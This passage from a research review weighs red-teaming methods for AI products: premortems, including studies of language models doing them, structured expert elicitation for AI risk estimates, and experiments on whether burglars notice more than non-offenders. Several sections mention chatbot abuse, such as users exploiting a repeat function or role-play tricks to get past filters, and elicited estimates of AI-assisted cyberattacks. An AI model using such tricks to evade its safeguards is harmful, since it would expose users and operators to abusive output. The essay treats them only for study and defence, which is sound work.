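The students then wrote down solutions, and their confidence rose again, most in the premortem group. The rise could be reasonable, since fixing a plan's faults makes it more trustworthy. It could also be false reassurance, because people who have just solved every problem they could think of may forget that there are others. The participants in the clinic workshops were also confident, despite what they had missed.

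Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were too confident before. If a team gives its plan a 90 percent chance of success and the true chance is 60 percent, a drop to 70 percent makes its estimate more accurate. If the team had correctly started at 60 percent, a drop to 40 would make it less accurate. The epidemic plan in the experiment was imaginary and had no outcome, so there was no way to check whether teams had become more realistic or just more pessimistic.

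Veinott and two later colleagues repeated the finding with a different plan (Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, 2020, *Premortem*). They told 53 students that their university's IT department had emailed everyone about a possible security breach, and that anyone who did not change their password within five days would lose network access. One group imagined that this plan had failed completely, another imagined that it had succeeded completely, and a control group did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the group that imagined failure than in the others, by a large margin for this kind of research (a standardised difference of 0.81). The group that imagined success was about as confident as the control group.

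A second experiment, with 43 students, compared people who did the premortem alone with people who discussed their reasons and solutions in a group. Confidence did not differ significantly between the two conditions, which Keysor and colleagues take as a sign that group discussion did no harm. However, with only about 20 people in each condition, the experiment would probably have detected only a large difference. It also measured confidence, so it cannot show whether groups or individuals list more of a plan's real faults.

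These results have remained little known. In 2015, five years after the epidemic experiment, *Joy Leads to Overconfidence, and a Simple Countermeasure* reported that a search had found no empirical evidence that the premortem works against overconfidence.

### Do teams find better risks, or only more of them?

An experiment on a torpedo design is much more relevant to red teams. In *How to catch a black swan*, Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six. According to *The premortem*, the researchers trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem and gave them all the same plan to add a proximity fuse to a torpedo that had previously exploded only on contact. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

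Senior academics then judged the results without knowing which method each team had used. They scored each risk for creativity and plausibility, and each change to the plan for creativity and usefulness. A risk or change counted as "quality" if it scored above 70 on both scales, so a team could not do well by listing many obvious or absurd problems. The premortem teams found significantly more quality risks and proposed more effective changes.

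The scenario came from a real project that had run into risks its planners had missed. Gallop and colleagues call these black swans, meaning hard-to-predict and potentially catastrophic events. The judges checked which teams had thought of them, and the premortem teams did better here too. Like a test on known bugs, this check is much harder to pass with reasons that merely sound convincing.

There are several reasons for caution. People within a team influence each other, so the experiment is closer to a comparison of about 20 teams than of 101 individuals. With roughly ten teams in each group, only a large difference is likely to be statistically significant, and a repeat with more teams might well find a smaller one. Gallop's dissertation, also called *How to Catch a Black Swan*, describes the premortem as superior in three of its hypothesis tests, which suggests it was not superior in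 all of them. All the teams also worked on a single scenario, involving a torpedo fuse, so the result may not apply to a hospital rota or a chatbot.

The comparison was also with brainstorming, which has the weaknesses that private writing is meant to correct. Gallop and colleagues attribute the result to the premortem's ability to overcome "deliberate ignorance" and make it easier for people to offer different views. If so, a team might do equally well by privately writing down what could go wrong, without imagining that the plan had already failed. A third set of teams using that method would have helped to test this.

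Researchers at Michigan Technological University compared the premortem with a similar exercise in which people consider the worst-case scenario. In one experiment, 72 members of university organisations assessed their own group's plan for an engineering task. The two methods did not differ significantly in the number of reasons for failure or solutions they produced. In another, 82 people assessed a complex and unfamiliar plan, and those who did the premortem gave more reasons. The premortem's advantage over other ways of thinking about failure may therefore depend on the plan, and perhaps on how well people already know it.

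In both experiments, the two methods led people to different categories of reasons and solutions. This could matter more to a red team than the totals, because if a premortem and a worst-case exercise direct attention to different parts of a system, doing each once should reveal more than doing either twice. But nobody checked the reasons against real failures, so some of the differences could be among reasons that were wrong.

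Practitioners' accounts of premortems are more favourable than the experimental results. Miller, who co-wrote the Atlantic Council article, led a red team that reviewed US military concepts and strategies from 2002 to 2007. In each of about two dozen reviews, the team and its sponsors learned something new from a premortem. That is encouraging, but most groups of experts would learn something new from spending an hour criticising a plan by any method.

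### Do people act on what they imagine?

A list of risks only helps if somebody changes the plan. The best evidence that this can happen comes from a field experiment with students training to be army officers, also at Michigan Tech. *Premortem light* (2016) reports that 48 of them worked in small teams on six unfamiliar outdoor challenges. Each team used a short version of the premortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking plans for the other half. The final count was 52 cadets.

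With the premortem, the teams made better plans, were less likely to get stuck on one idea, and made fewer errors. They took no longer on the course as a whole. Because each team tried both methods, a few unusually able teams could not have produced the difference. The teams also made these errors while carrying out their plans, whereas most other premortem experiments end with participants' written answers. But the cadets carried out their own plans within minutes of making them and could change them freely. An AI red team usually has to persuade someone else to change a nearly finished product.

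A much larger set of studies found no effect on what people did. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports three experiments and a pilot with a total of 2,345 people, who worked alone and online. In the experiments, 937 people predicted basketball playoff results, 708 made predictions about fantasy football, and 615 set themselves a health goal, while the 85 people in the pilot solved anagrams. Everyone except those with health goals could earn money for a good result.

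After making a prediction or setting a goal, some participants imagined that they had done badly and listed at least two reasons why. Others imagined doing well, imagined the outcome without being told whether it was good or bad, or did no exercise. Participants could then try to improve their results, for example by doing research or revising a prediction. The premortem reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining success, but those who did it were no more likely to take action.

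They also explained their imagined failures in a self-serving way. Compared with people who explained an imagined success, they attributed the outcome more to things outside their control, such as the weather or bad luck, and less to their own skill or effort. This may have been partly correct for the basketball predictions, since a fan at home can't influence the game, but it is less justified for a health goal or an anagram.

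Some of Klein's own examples fit the pattern. In a premortem at a very large company, an executive said a billion-dollar sustainability project had "failed" because interest faded when the chief executive retired. Another blamed a government agency for revising its policies. A company can prepare for both events, but neither explanation involves a mistake by the team.

A red team might do the same, although no experiment has tested this. If a company told its chatbot team that the product had failed, somebody would probably write "trolls attacked it". That might be true, but the engineers would need an answer such as "we shipped a function that repeats whatever a user types" to know what to fix. The risk seems greatest when the people doing the premortem also designed the system, because they have the most to gain from blaming outsiders. *A Brief Guide to Designing and Evaluating Human-Centered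 Interactive Machine Learning* suggests working backwards from each imagined failure to find what might have led to a different result. This could help, because a team that blamed trolls would then have to ask which of its own choices had given them the opportunity.

The contrast with the cadets may arise because Gandhi and colleagues studied individuals who wrote a list that no one else had to act on, whereas Klein's procedure hands the list to a project manager whose job is to improve the plan. Klein and two co-authors had already complained about the misuse of premortems on Wall Street in an unpublished 2019 manuscript. The 2021 result is therefore weak evidence against a well-run team premortem, but it does suggest that imagining failure won't produce changes by itself.

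The table sets out the main results of the experiments under five measures.

| Experiment | Number of reasons | Quality | Confidence | Action or performance | Match to real failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989) | About 30% more | Not scored | – | – | – |
| Veinott and colleagues | – | – | Fell about twice as much as with pros and cons | – | – |
| Gallop and colleagues | – | More risks that were both creative and plausible | – | More effective changes to the plan | More of the risks that the real project had missed |
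| *Premortem light* | – | Better plans | – | Fewer errors, no extra time | – |
| Michigan Tech, against a worst-case exercise | More in one experiment, no clear difference in another | Different categories of reasons | – | – | – |
| Keysor and colleagues | – | – | Fell more than after imagined success or an unrelated task | – | – |
| Gandhi and colleagues | – | More causes outside the person's control | Fell, especially compared with imagined success | No difference | – |

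In three separate sets of experiments, premortems lowered confidence. The claim that matters most to red teams is that premortems reveal more real failures, but almost all the support for it comes from the torpedo study, which nobody appears to have repeated with another scenario.

### Premortems for AI products

Nobody appears to have published an experiment in which one team did a premortem on an AI product, a similar team used another method, and researchers compared the risks each team listed with the failures that appeared after release. Govers and colleagues note that few studies have looked at any form of structured brainstorming about the effects of AI systems. Their work is the nearest available test, though it examines two exercises other than premortems.

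One exercise was the Futures Wheel, in which a team puts a development at the centre of a diagram and repeatedly asks what would happen next. Here the development was an AI product becoming mainstream. As in a premortem, the team takes a future event for granted, but it assumes that the product has succeeded and looks for consequences. This may help teams find harms that arise because a product is popular, which they could overlook if they imagined a failed launch. In the other exercise, Empathy Mapping, teams chose two people affected by the product, one they could relate to and one they couldn't, and considered what each would see, hear, think and feel.

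In ten workshops, 54 people imagined the effects of a chatbot companion and of a system for allocating donated kidneys, some with help from an AI tool. The tool improved the quality of the teams' assessments of the chatbot but made little difference for the kidney system, where expert knowledge mattered more. Measures of quality included whether an effect was plausible and whether other teams had missed it. As in most of the premortem experiments, the researchers did not check which of the imagined effects later occurred.

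### Premortems by language models

Language models can do a premortem in seconds, so a company might want to hand the exercise to them. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested whether a premortem makes the models' predictions more accurate. They gave four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 100 questions about events that had not yet happened when the models' training ended. They asked each model for a probability with a plain prompt and with 37 variations, one of which was a premortem.

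The researchers scored accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. The models averaged between 0.208 and 0.227, only slightly better than always answering 50 percent. The premortem improved the score by 0.008, which is too small to distinguish from chance. None of the other prompts significantly improved the forecasts either, and two made them clearly worse, so the result is as much evidence about the limits of rewording a question as about premortems. The models were also far weaker than today's.

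A premortem could help a red team if it draws attention to the right issues, even if it doesn't improve forecasts. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) examined whether models can tell in advance which issues will matter in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* They defined a crux as a factual question that a model answers differently in separate attempts at the same forecast, and whose answer could change the conclusion. They asked a model to predict the cruxes for 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, using 11 prompts, including a premortem. They then compared its predictions with the cruxes found by reading up to 30 finished forecasts for each question.

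To measure agreement, the researchers pooled the two lists and grouped cruxes that meant the same thing. About 40 percent of the groups contained cruxes from both lists. The figure would have been about 71 percent if they had shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from. The model's expectations therefore largely differed from the real points of disagreement.

The forecasts on Metaculus questions drew on web searches that the predicting model did not have, which might explain some of the gap. But the gap also appeared in forecasts of 59 basketball games, even though the model had the scouting reports that those forecasts were based on. For one game, the model listed free throws as a likely crux, but the forecasts differed over whether a team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Asking for more specific cruxes did not increase the overlap.

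Reber and colleagues did not score the premortem prompt separately, and a point on which forecasts disagree is not the same as a product failure. Even so, the finding is a reason to doubt that the concerns a model lists in advance are a good guide to the problems that arise once work begins. A company that asks a model for a premortem should treat the answers as ideas to test.

Language models do benefit from thinking about harm when they can use the results immediately. In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe "premortem reasoning", in which a model lists the harms its answer could cause, works out their consequences, and then writes an answer that avoids them. They tested it on 2,652 harmful requests about finance, law and medicine, using other language models to rate the answers from 1 (harmless) to 5. With one small model, Gemma-7B, the average rating fell from 3.15 to 2.38.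 An ordinary instruction to be safe lowered it only to 2.82, and asking the model to reason step by step raised it slightly, to 3.23.

The last comparison suggests that thinking about specific harms helped, but thinking for longer did not. Like the cadets, the model was checking its own plan just before carrying it out. However, Kim and colleagues measured how safe the answers were, not whether the model listed the harms that a red team or the public would have found. A model can give a safer answer after listing the wrong harm, for example because the exercise makes it more cautious in general.

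*PreFlect* (2026) presents a method in which an AI agent criticises its plan for a multi-step task before acting, so that it can avoid mistakes rather than repair them afterwards. The method's developers found future failures inherently difficult to anticipate, so they also gave the agent a collection of recurring errors and successes from earlier tasks.

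## What does structured expert elicitation add to a search for failures?

A premortem produces a list of possible causes of failure but no estimate of how likely each one is. A company with 40 worries about its chatbot and time to test only 10 needs a way to choose. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting, checking and combining experts' judgements, usually as probabilities or quantities. Governments and international bodies have used it where data are scarce, for example on nuclear safety, food-borne disease and the volcano on Montserrat. A chatbot company could use it to estimate how many people will try on the first day to make the bot abusive, or how often a particular trick will get past the filters.

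### Delphi and the IDEA protocol

Delphi is the oldest of the three best-known procedures. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces it to a 1963 paper and lists its principles as repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction. An organiser sends every expert the same questions, collects the answers privately, and sends back a summary without names. The experts revise their answers, and the process repeats for a set number of rounds or until the answers settle. Anonymity makes it harder for the panel to defer to its most senior member, although experts may still move their answers towards the middle of the group because that is where the others are.

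The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) is a modified Delphi that adds a conversation. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, describe these steps:

1. Each expert investigates the question alone. They give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits.
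2. A facilitator shows everyone how their estimates compare.
3. The experts discuss their evidence and reasoning, and what the question means.
4. Each expert makes a second estimate in private.
5. The organiser combines the second estimates mathematically.

The experts discuss the questions to share evidence and to catch cases where two people have read the same question differently. They don't have to agree. Asking for lower and upper limits as well as a best guess is meant to reduce overconfidence.

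### Cooke's classical model

Neither procedure checks whether a particular expert is good at making estimates. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed one in the 1980s that does, now known as the classical model. It works as follows:

1. The analyst writes test questions from the experts' field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts do not.
2. For every question, each expert gives three numbers: a low value that the truth has a 5 percent chance of falling below, a middle value that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high value that it has a 5 percent chance of exceeding.
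3. The analyst uses the test questions to score each expert on calibration (whether the truth falls within their ranges as often as it should) and informativeness (how narrow the ranges are).
4. The analyst turns the scores into weights and uses them to combine the experts' answers to the real questions.

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give the formulas. The expert's three numbers divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth in 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of cases. Call these expected shares p1 to p4, and call the shares that the expert achieved on M test questions s1 to s4. The analyst calculates

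D = 2M × [s1 ln(s1/p1) + s2 ln(s2/p2) + s3 ln(s3/p3) + s4 ln(s4/p4)].

The calibration score C is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a D at least this large by chance, which the analyst finds from a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Analysts often treat a score below 0.05 as a failure. The information score I is zero if the expert spreads probability evenly over the whole range of possible answers, and rises as the expert concentrates it. The weight of expert i is

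w_i = (C_i × I_i) / (sum of C × I over all experts).

The analyst can also set a cut-off for C, below which an expert gets no weight.

Suppose three experts advise a company on a chatbot launch, and each first answers ten test questions about the logs of an earlier product. The second column shows how many true answers fell into each of the expert's four intervals, from lowest to highest. The information scores are invented, and the rest follows from the formulas.

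| Expert | True answers in each interval | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 58% |
| B | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 0.39 | 1.5 | 41% |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 3.0 | 0.4% |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges and probably sounded the most knowledgeable, but six of the ten true answers fell outside those ranges, when only one should have. The company then asks how likely it is that more than 1,000 people will attack the chatbot on its first day. A says 40 percent, B says 20 and C says 95. The panel's answer is 52 percent with equal weights and 32 percent with Cooke's weights.

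The scores are better at identifying someone like C than at ranking A and B. Hanea and Nane describe two experts with calibration scores of 0.83 and 0.39 whose answers differed only in four middle values. The expert with the lower score got those four exactly right but lost marks because of how the formula counts answers that fall on a boundary. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 test questions, more than the eight to ten that Cooke first suggested.

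### How accurate are the combined estimates?

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 studies in which 530 experts answered a total of 580 test questions. About three-quarters of the experts failed the calibration test at the 5 percent level. To test whether weighting experts by performance helps on new questions, the researchers calculated the weights from 80 percent of each study's test questions and scored the panel on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, and the panel's combined score was 1.63 times as high on average. The gain came from narrower ranges, since calibration was slightly worse with performance weights (0.43) than with equal weights (0.54).

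The combined score may favour Cooke's method because both the score and the method's weights multiply calibration by informativeness. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) made this objection to an earlier comparison, which had also scored the panels on the same questions that set their weights. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) used a different measure of error on simulated panels of eight experts. Weights that kept all eight reduced the error on new questions by 13 to 19 percent compared with equal weights. When the analyst chose the cut-off that gave the best score on the test questions, one or two experts received almost all the weight, and the panel did little or no better than with equal weights. A company that uses the method should therefore be cautious about relying on only one or two experts.

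Most of the improvement comes from asking experts how uncertain they are and combining their full probability distributions, which doesn't require test questions. In one of the studies that Cooke and colleagues analysed, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, because a few very high guesses pulled it up, but the median of their combined distributions was close to 200. Across all the studies, averaging the medians produced errors about 1.46 times as large as combining the distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as combining them with weights based on experts' performance on test questions.

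The form of the experts' estimates also affects whether a larger panel is worth paying for. According to *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, adding experts and making a panel more diverse can reduce its accuracy if each member gives a single figure, but both help if members give probabilities.

The main test of IDEA compared predictions with what later happened. Hemming and colleagues invited 305 people to make predictions about the Great Barrier Reef, and randomly assigned the 76 who took part to eight groups. The 14 questions covered topics such as starfish density, turtle strandings and water temperature, and monitoring programmes later supplied the answers. The groups' combined estimates were almost always better than those of individuals, and discussion improved both. However, every group used IDEA, so the study can't show whether IDEA works better than an ordinary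 meeting followed by a private vote.

### Do status and experience predict accuracy?

People expect more experienced experts to perform better. *Expert Status and Performance* reports that in three workshops, experts' years of experience had a correlation of about 0.5 with how well their colleagues expected them to perform.

The reef predictions gave little support to this expectation. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* found no clear difference in performance by academic title, age, employer or previous work as an adviser on the reef. The 54 participants who had published at least one paper or technical report were better calibrated than the other 22, by the equivalent of about two questions in 14. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, people forecast whether published research findings would hold up when others repeated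 the studies. Education, publications and experience had no detectable relationship with accuracy, but numeracy had a moderate one. More accurate participants were also more likely to mention that a claim was outside their field.

Specialists may even do worse on their own subject. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* reports an average Brier score of 0.61 for researchers' forecasts about studies in their own area and 0.52 for other studies. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50 percent would have scored better than either. The difference between the two scores could be due to chance, but the specialists were more optimistic about work in their own area.

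Some expertise is still better than none. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical college were better calibrated and more informative than their students on technical questions. The reef study and the replication study mostly compared people who already knew something about the subject, which leaves less room for experience to make a difference.

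A company that hires former trolls should therefore expect them to know more about trolls than its engineers do, but it can't assume that the most notorious one will estimate probabilities best. Cooke writes in the magazine Resources that good forecasting does not correlate with citations or status. A short set of test questions would be a better guide to forecasting skill, and former trolls could answer them as easily as professors could.

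### Who writes the questions?

All three procedures estimate answers to questions that somebody has already written down, whereas a red team has to find the questions. For example, once somebody at Microsoft had asked whether users would abuse Tay's repeat function, a developer could have tried the function and removed it the same afternoon, without a panel to estimate the probability of abuse.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, make the same distinction between scenario building, which maps how a hazard could lead to harm, and risk estimation, which assigns likelihood and severity. They argue that scenarios are needed for a complete picture and estimates for decisions about trade-offs. Elicitation is mainly a tool for risk estimation. It can help a red team decide which suspected failures to test first, or supply the weights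 for severity-weighted coverage.

Some Delphi studies begin with an open round, in which experts privately list the issues they consider important and the organiser turns the lists into a questionnaire. This lets experts raise questions the organiser missed, and they work independently, as they do when writing privately in a premortem. But an open round can collect only what the experts already suspect, and they don't interact with the system while making their lists. The warfarin clinic's hazard workshops had similar gaps.

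How the organiser filters the experts' lists also affects which failures get tested. Suppose each of nine experts independently has a 5 percent chance of naming a certain failure. The chance that at least one names it is 37 percent. If the organiser shortens the questionnaire by keeping only issues that two or more experts raised, the chance that the failure stays on it drops to 7 percent. That rule is reasonable for a survey of opinion but harmful in a search for failures, where an idea that only one person had may be the most valuable. A red team using an open round should keep such ideas and test them, however odd they look.

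A scenario workshop held before the estimates closes part of the gap, but its organisers still decide where to look. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) worked repeatedly with four security experts to choose nine kinds of cyberattack, then broke each attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' known techniques. This covers familiar attacks well, but a participant would have to think of any technique missing from the catalogue. No published study appears to have checked how many of an AI product's later failures had been raised in the open round of a Delphi on that product.

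### Adversaries who respond to defences

Expert estimates of how attackers behave can mislead a company because attackers respond to what defenders do. Suppose a panel estimates that 80 percent of a chatbot's attackers will use its repeat function, which works 90 percent of the time, and that 20 percent will use role play, which works 60 percent of the time. Together, these estimates imply that 84 percent of attackers will succeed. The company then removes the repeat function. If the attackers' habits stayed the same, only 12 percent would now succeed, but if everyone who had planned to use the function switched to role play, 60 percent would. Even if the panel's estimates were accurate when it made them, the company could expect the success rate to fall by 72 percentage points and see it fall by only 24.

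Analysts of terrorism risk have long argued over this problem, because guarding one target can send an attacker to another. Critics say that elicited attack probabilities treat an attacker's decision like a natural event that doesn't respond to defenses. Attackers may also know things that the experts don't, including their own plans.

Some analysts use game theory to address this. They assume the attacker chooses after seeing the defence, work out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, and recommend the defence that leaves the least harm. In the chatbot example, this means planning for the 60 percent. The approach avoids guessing at attackers' habits, but it requires knowing what the attacker wants. It can also overstate the danger from people who are neither well informed nor persistent, such as a troll who wants a funny screenshot and may give up when the first trick fails.

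Defenders of elicitation answer that the probabilities describe the experts' uncertainty about the attacker, not a fixed property of the attacker. Experts can give a separate probability for each defence the company is considering and update it when the defences change. For the chatbot, the panel would estimate the share of people, q, who would switch to role play if the repeat function were removed. The success rate among the original attackers would then be 12 + 48q percent, or 36 percent if half switched.

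The two replies are compatible, since a game needs estimates of the attacker's aims and abilities. They also suggest a sensible use for people who know the adversaries. An engineer can measure how often role play works, but a former member of a troll community is better placed to say whether its users would give up when a trick is blocked or take the block as a challenge. Neither reply helps with a route missing from the list. If attackers invent a third trick, the forecast may be wrong even if the estimate of q is correct.

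### Elicitation in studies of AI risk

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked a panel about a criminal group that has already used email fraud to get into a large company's systems and now needs working malware. They told the panel that the group would succeed 25 percent of the time without AI. They then showed the panel five hacking exercises of increasing difficulty and asked, for each one, how likely the group would be to succeed if that exercise were the hardest its AI model could solve.

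They invited 20 experts; 11 accepted and seven answered every question. They later excluded responses from two who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The online workshop followed the IDEA protocol and lasted two hours, with 15 minutes for each exercise. The panel thought that the models of the time would raise the chance of success to between 30 and 35 percent, and that a model able to solve the hardest exercises would raise it to between 40 and 65 percent.

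Much of that spread came from a disagreement between the two groups the organisers had split the panel into. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard technical problems would help them a great deal. Group B thought that results on neat exercises are weak evidence about the messy work of building real malware. On the fourth exercise, three members of group A settled on 55 to 60 percent, while a member of group B had started at 35. A company that convened only one of these groups to assess its model would have seen fairly good agreement and had no sign that another group would answer differently.

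The effect of discussion on individuals is also hard to interpret. On the easiest exercise, one expert in group B moved from 75 percent to 30 after hearing from two colleagues whose estimates were both about 25. The discussion may have cleared up a misreading, or the expert may have deferred to the others. Participants also asked what defences the company had, how long the criminals had to succeed and how well they could use a language model. An elicitation can therefore expose gaps in the scenario its organisers wrote, though that is not its main purpose.

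The larger study by Murray and colleagues, published in December 2025, used a human panel for one of its nine scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized business. Nine of the 43 security experts they approached took part. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes the full approach, which uses IDEA's four-part questions to reduce overconfidence. Each expert had to make 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, then revise them after a discussion led by superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The process takes weeks or months.

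The experts differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This may be partly because only probabilities are capped at 100 percent. If experts knew the limits of their knowledge, those whose estimates were far from the group's average would tend to give wider ranges. The correlation between this distance and the width of the range averaged 0.38, but it was 0.08 for one expert and 0.8 for another. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave an estimate with AI that was only a third of the figure without it.

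For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five invented security experts. On the ransomware scenario, the only one that both the model and the human panel estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average, but its quantities were up to 70 percent lower. Because the risk calculation multiplies these figures, the two panels' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The study's finding that AI raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios therefore depends heavily on the model's estimates, which differed from the human ones in the only available comparison. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

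Their model also largely leaves out how defenders would respond. The forecast of more successful attacks assumes that defences do not improve. The researchers did examine whether AI would lead attackers to choose larger targets, and for ransomware they found no clear sign that it would.

Neither study checked its estimates against what later happened, so agreement within the panels is no evidence that they were right. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports similar doubts from workshop participants: few experts understand both AI development and a specific area of risk, elicitation is expensive, and nobody yet knows whether superforecasters can usefully judge how much a model would help with one step of a cyberattack.

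A company releasing a chatbot is in a better position to find out, because it can answer many questions from its own logs within weeks. Before the launch, it could ask engineers, outside researchers and former trolls how many users will attempt a given kind of abuse in the first month, what share will succeed, and how many will try something else after a block. Scoring the answers would take little work and would show which advisers deserve more weight at the next release. Any successful attack that none of the questions covered would show what the panel had failed to imagine.

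## Do people with inside knowledge of an adversary notice what others miss?

A red team wants insiders mainly for what they notice. Experience and status were poor guides to forecasting skill in the elicitation studies, but a former troll who is bad at estimating probabilities might still see at once which feature of a new chatbot a troll would try first. The closest controlled evidence on this skill comes from research on burglary, because researchers can show the same houses to burglars, police officers and householders and compare what each group notices.

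### What burglars notice about a house

In *Recognition memory performance and residential burglary*, Logie, Wright and Decker (1992) showed photographs of houses to juvenile burglars, police officers and householders, and asked which ones would attract a burglar. They then gave everyone a surprise memory test using photographs of the houses, some with physical features changed. The burglars recognised the features best, the police came second and the householders last. Since nobody expected a test, the scores probably reflect what people had paid attention to rather than what they had tried to memorise.

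Wright, Logie and Decker (1995), in *Criminal Expertise and Offender Decision Making*, used the same design with active burglars and 35 non-offenders. The burglars again remembered the relevant features better, and they paid attention to a different mix of them. Differences in sex, age, race or social class did not explain the gap. Some non-offenders were also wrong about what prevents burglary, a mistake that a panel made up entirely of householders could share.

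In 2009 Garcia-Retamero and Dhami asked burglars, police officers and graduate students which of two homes was more likely to be burgled, given eight cues such as the location. The burglars and the police mostly used a short cut called "take-the-best", going through the cues in order of importance and deciding on the first one that distinguished the two homes. The students' choices fitted a method that adds up all the cues. But the police ranked the cues more like the students than like the burglars, who gave a lot of weight to security such as an alarm. The police are the most interesting group for a company, since they resemble its own security staff. They had apparently learned to decide quickly, like experts, without learning the burglars' priorities.

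That experiment had no outcome to check the answers against, so it shows only that the police disagreed with the burglars. Burglars' preferences are a reasonable standard for predicting which house a burglar would pick, but a poor one for judging whether a house has a weakness that no burglar has used yet.

Burglars also disagree among themselves. *Learning on the job* (Nee, van Gelder and colleagues, 2019) reviews earlier research and concludes that burglars usually give security measures little weight, because people make mistakes that leave a way in. A company that asked one former burglar whether alarms matter could therefore hear yes or no. The review finds firmer support for burglars' general picture of an ideal target, since several comparisons of burgled and unburgled homes point to the same features.

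In one experiment, *Simply criminal* (Snook, Dhami and Kavanagh, 2011), 40 burglars judged from photographs whether anyone was home in each of 20 houses, and their answers were checked against whether someone had been in when the picture was taken. The burglars did better than chance. They relied most on whether there was a vehicle outside, which was also the best predictor. However, most people would probably think of looking for a car, and without a comparison group the experiment can't show that burglars are better at this than anyone else.

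### A burglary in a virtual street

Nee and colleagues also ran the most detailed comparison. They recruited 56 experienced burglars and 50 other offenders in British prisons, along with 55 non-offenders. They found the non-offenders mainly through job centres and community centres so that the groups would have similar backgrounds. Each person used a laptop to explore a virtual row of five terraced houses, choose one and burgle it. The house contained up to 159 things to steal, some in plain sight and others hidden.

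| Average result or share of group | Burglars | Other offenders | Non-offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance covered before going in | 115 m | 95 m | 80 m |
| Chose a house at the end of the row | 73% | 44% | 49% |
| Went in at the back | 52% | 38% | 31% |
| Items taken | 15 | 17 | 20 |
| Value of the items | €2,571 | €2,597 | €2,927 |
| Found the hidden jewellery | 14 or 15 people | 6 to 8 people | 6 people |

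The burglars covered more of the street than the non-offenders in about the same time, and clearly preferred the end houses, which are easier to enter and leave. The evidence on back doors is weaker than reported. Nee and colleagues give a p-value of 0.04, but their test statistic (5.19, with two degrees of freedom) corresponds to about 0.075, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Nee and colleagues had predicted from earlier work that, once inside, burglars would be faster than non-offenders and take more valuable goods, but the non-offenders finished about a minute and a half sooner and left with goods worth slightly more. The non-offenders rushed from room to room picking up large televisions and computers, which are valuable in a simulation but awkward to carry down a real street. The burglars searched longer and took smaller, lighter things. Scoring the groups only by the value of their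 haul would have made experience look useless. A red team can make the same mistake if it counts harmful outputs without asking whether a real attacker would want them.

The search for hidden jewellery is the closest any of these experiments comes to measuring coverage. The three most valuable small items, a ring, a necklace and a passport, were in a jewellery box inside a filing cabinet. Most people in both groups missed them, but about 26 percent of the burglars found them, compared with 11 percent of the non-offenders. At those rates, and if people searched independently, it would take about eight burglars or 20 non-offenders for a 90 percent chance that at least one found the box. Non-offenders could therefore find it too, and a larger group of them could have made up for their inexperience. Nee and colleagues picked out these items after seeing the results, so the true difference may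 be smaller.

The way the researchers chose the burglars may also have exaggerated the differences. To count as an expert, a prisoner had to meet two of four criteria, one of which was making remarks during the virtual burglary that showed knowledge of burglary. All three researchers then had to agree. This could have excluded experienced burglars who did badly, making experienced burglars look more skilful than they are.

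### Does the skill come from burglary or from crime in general?

If anyone with a criminal past could do what burglars do, a company worried about one troll board could recruit testers from almost any hostile group. The results from the virtual street are mixed. The preference for end houses clearly separated burglars from other offenders, who chose them no more often than non-offenders did. On most other measures, the other offenders fell between burglars and non-offenders or could not be distinguished from burglars. For example, the three groups did not differ significantly in how long they spent on the floor with the main bedrooms, though Nee and colleagues take it as a sign of efficiency that burglars spent more time there than on any other floor.

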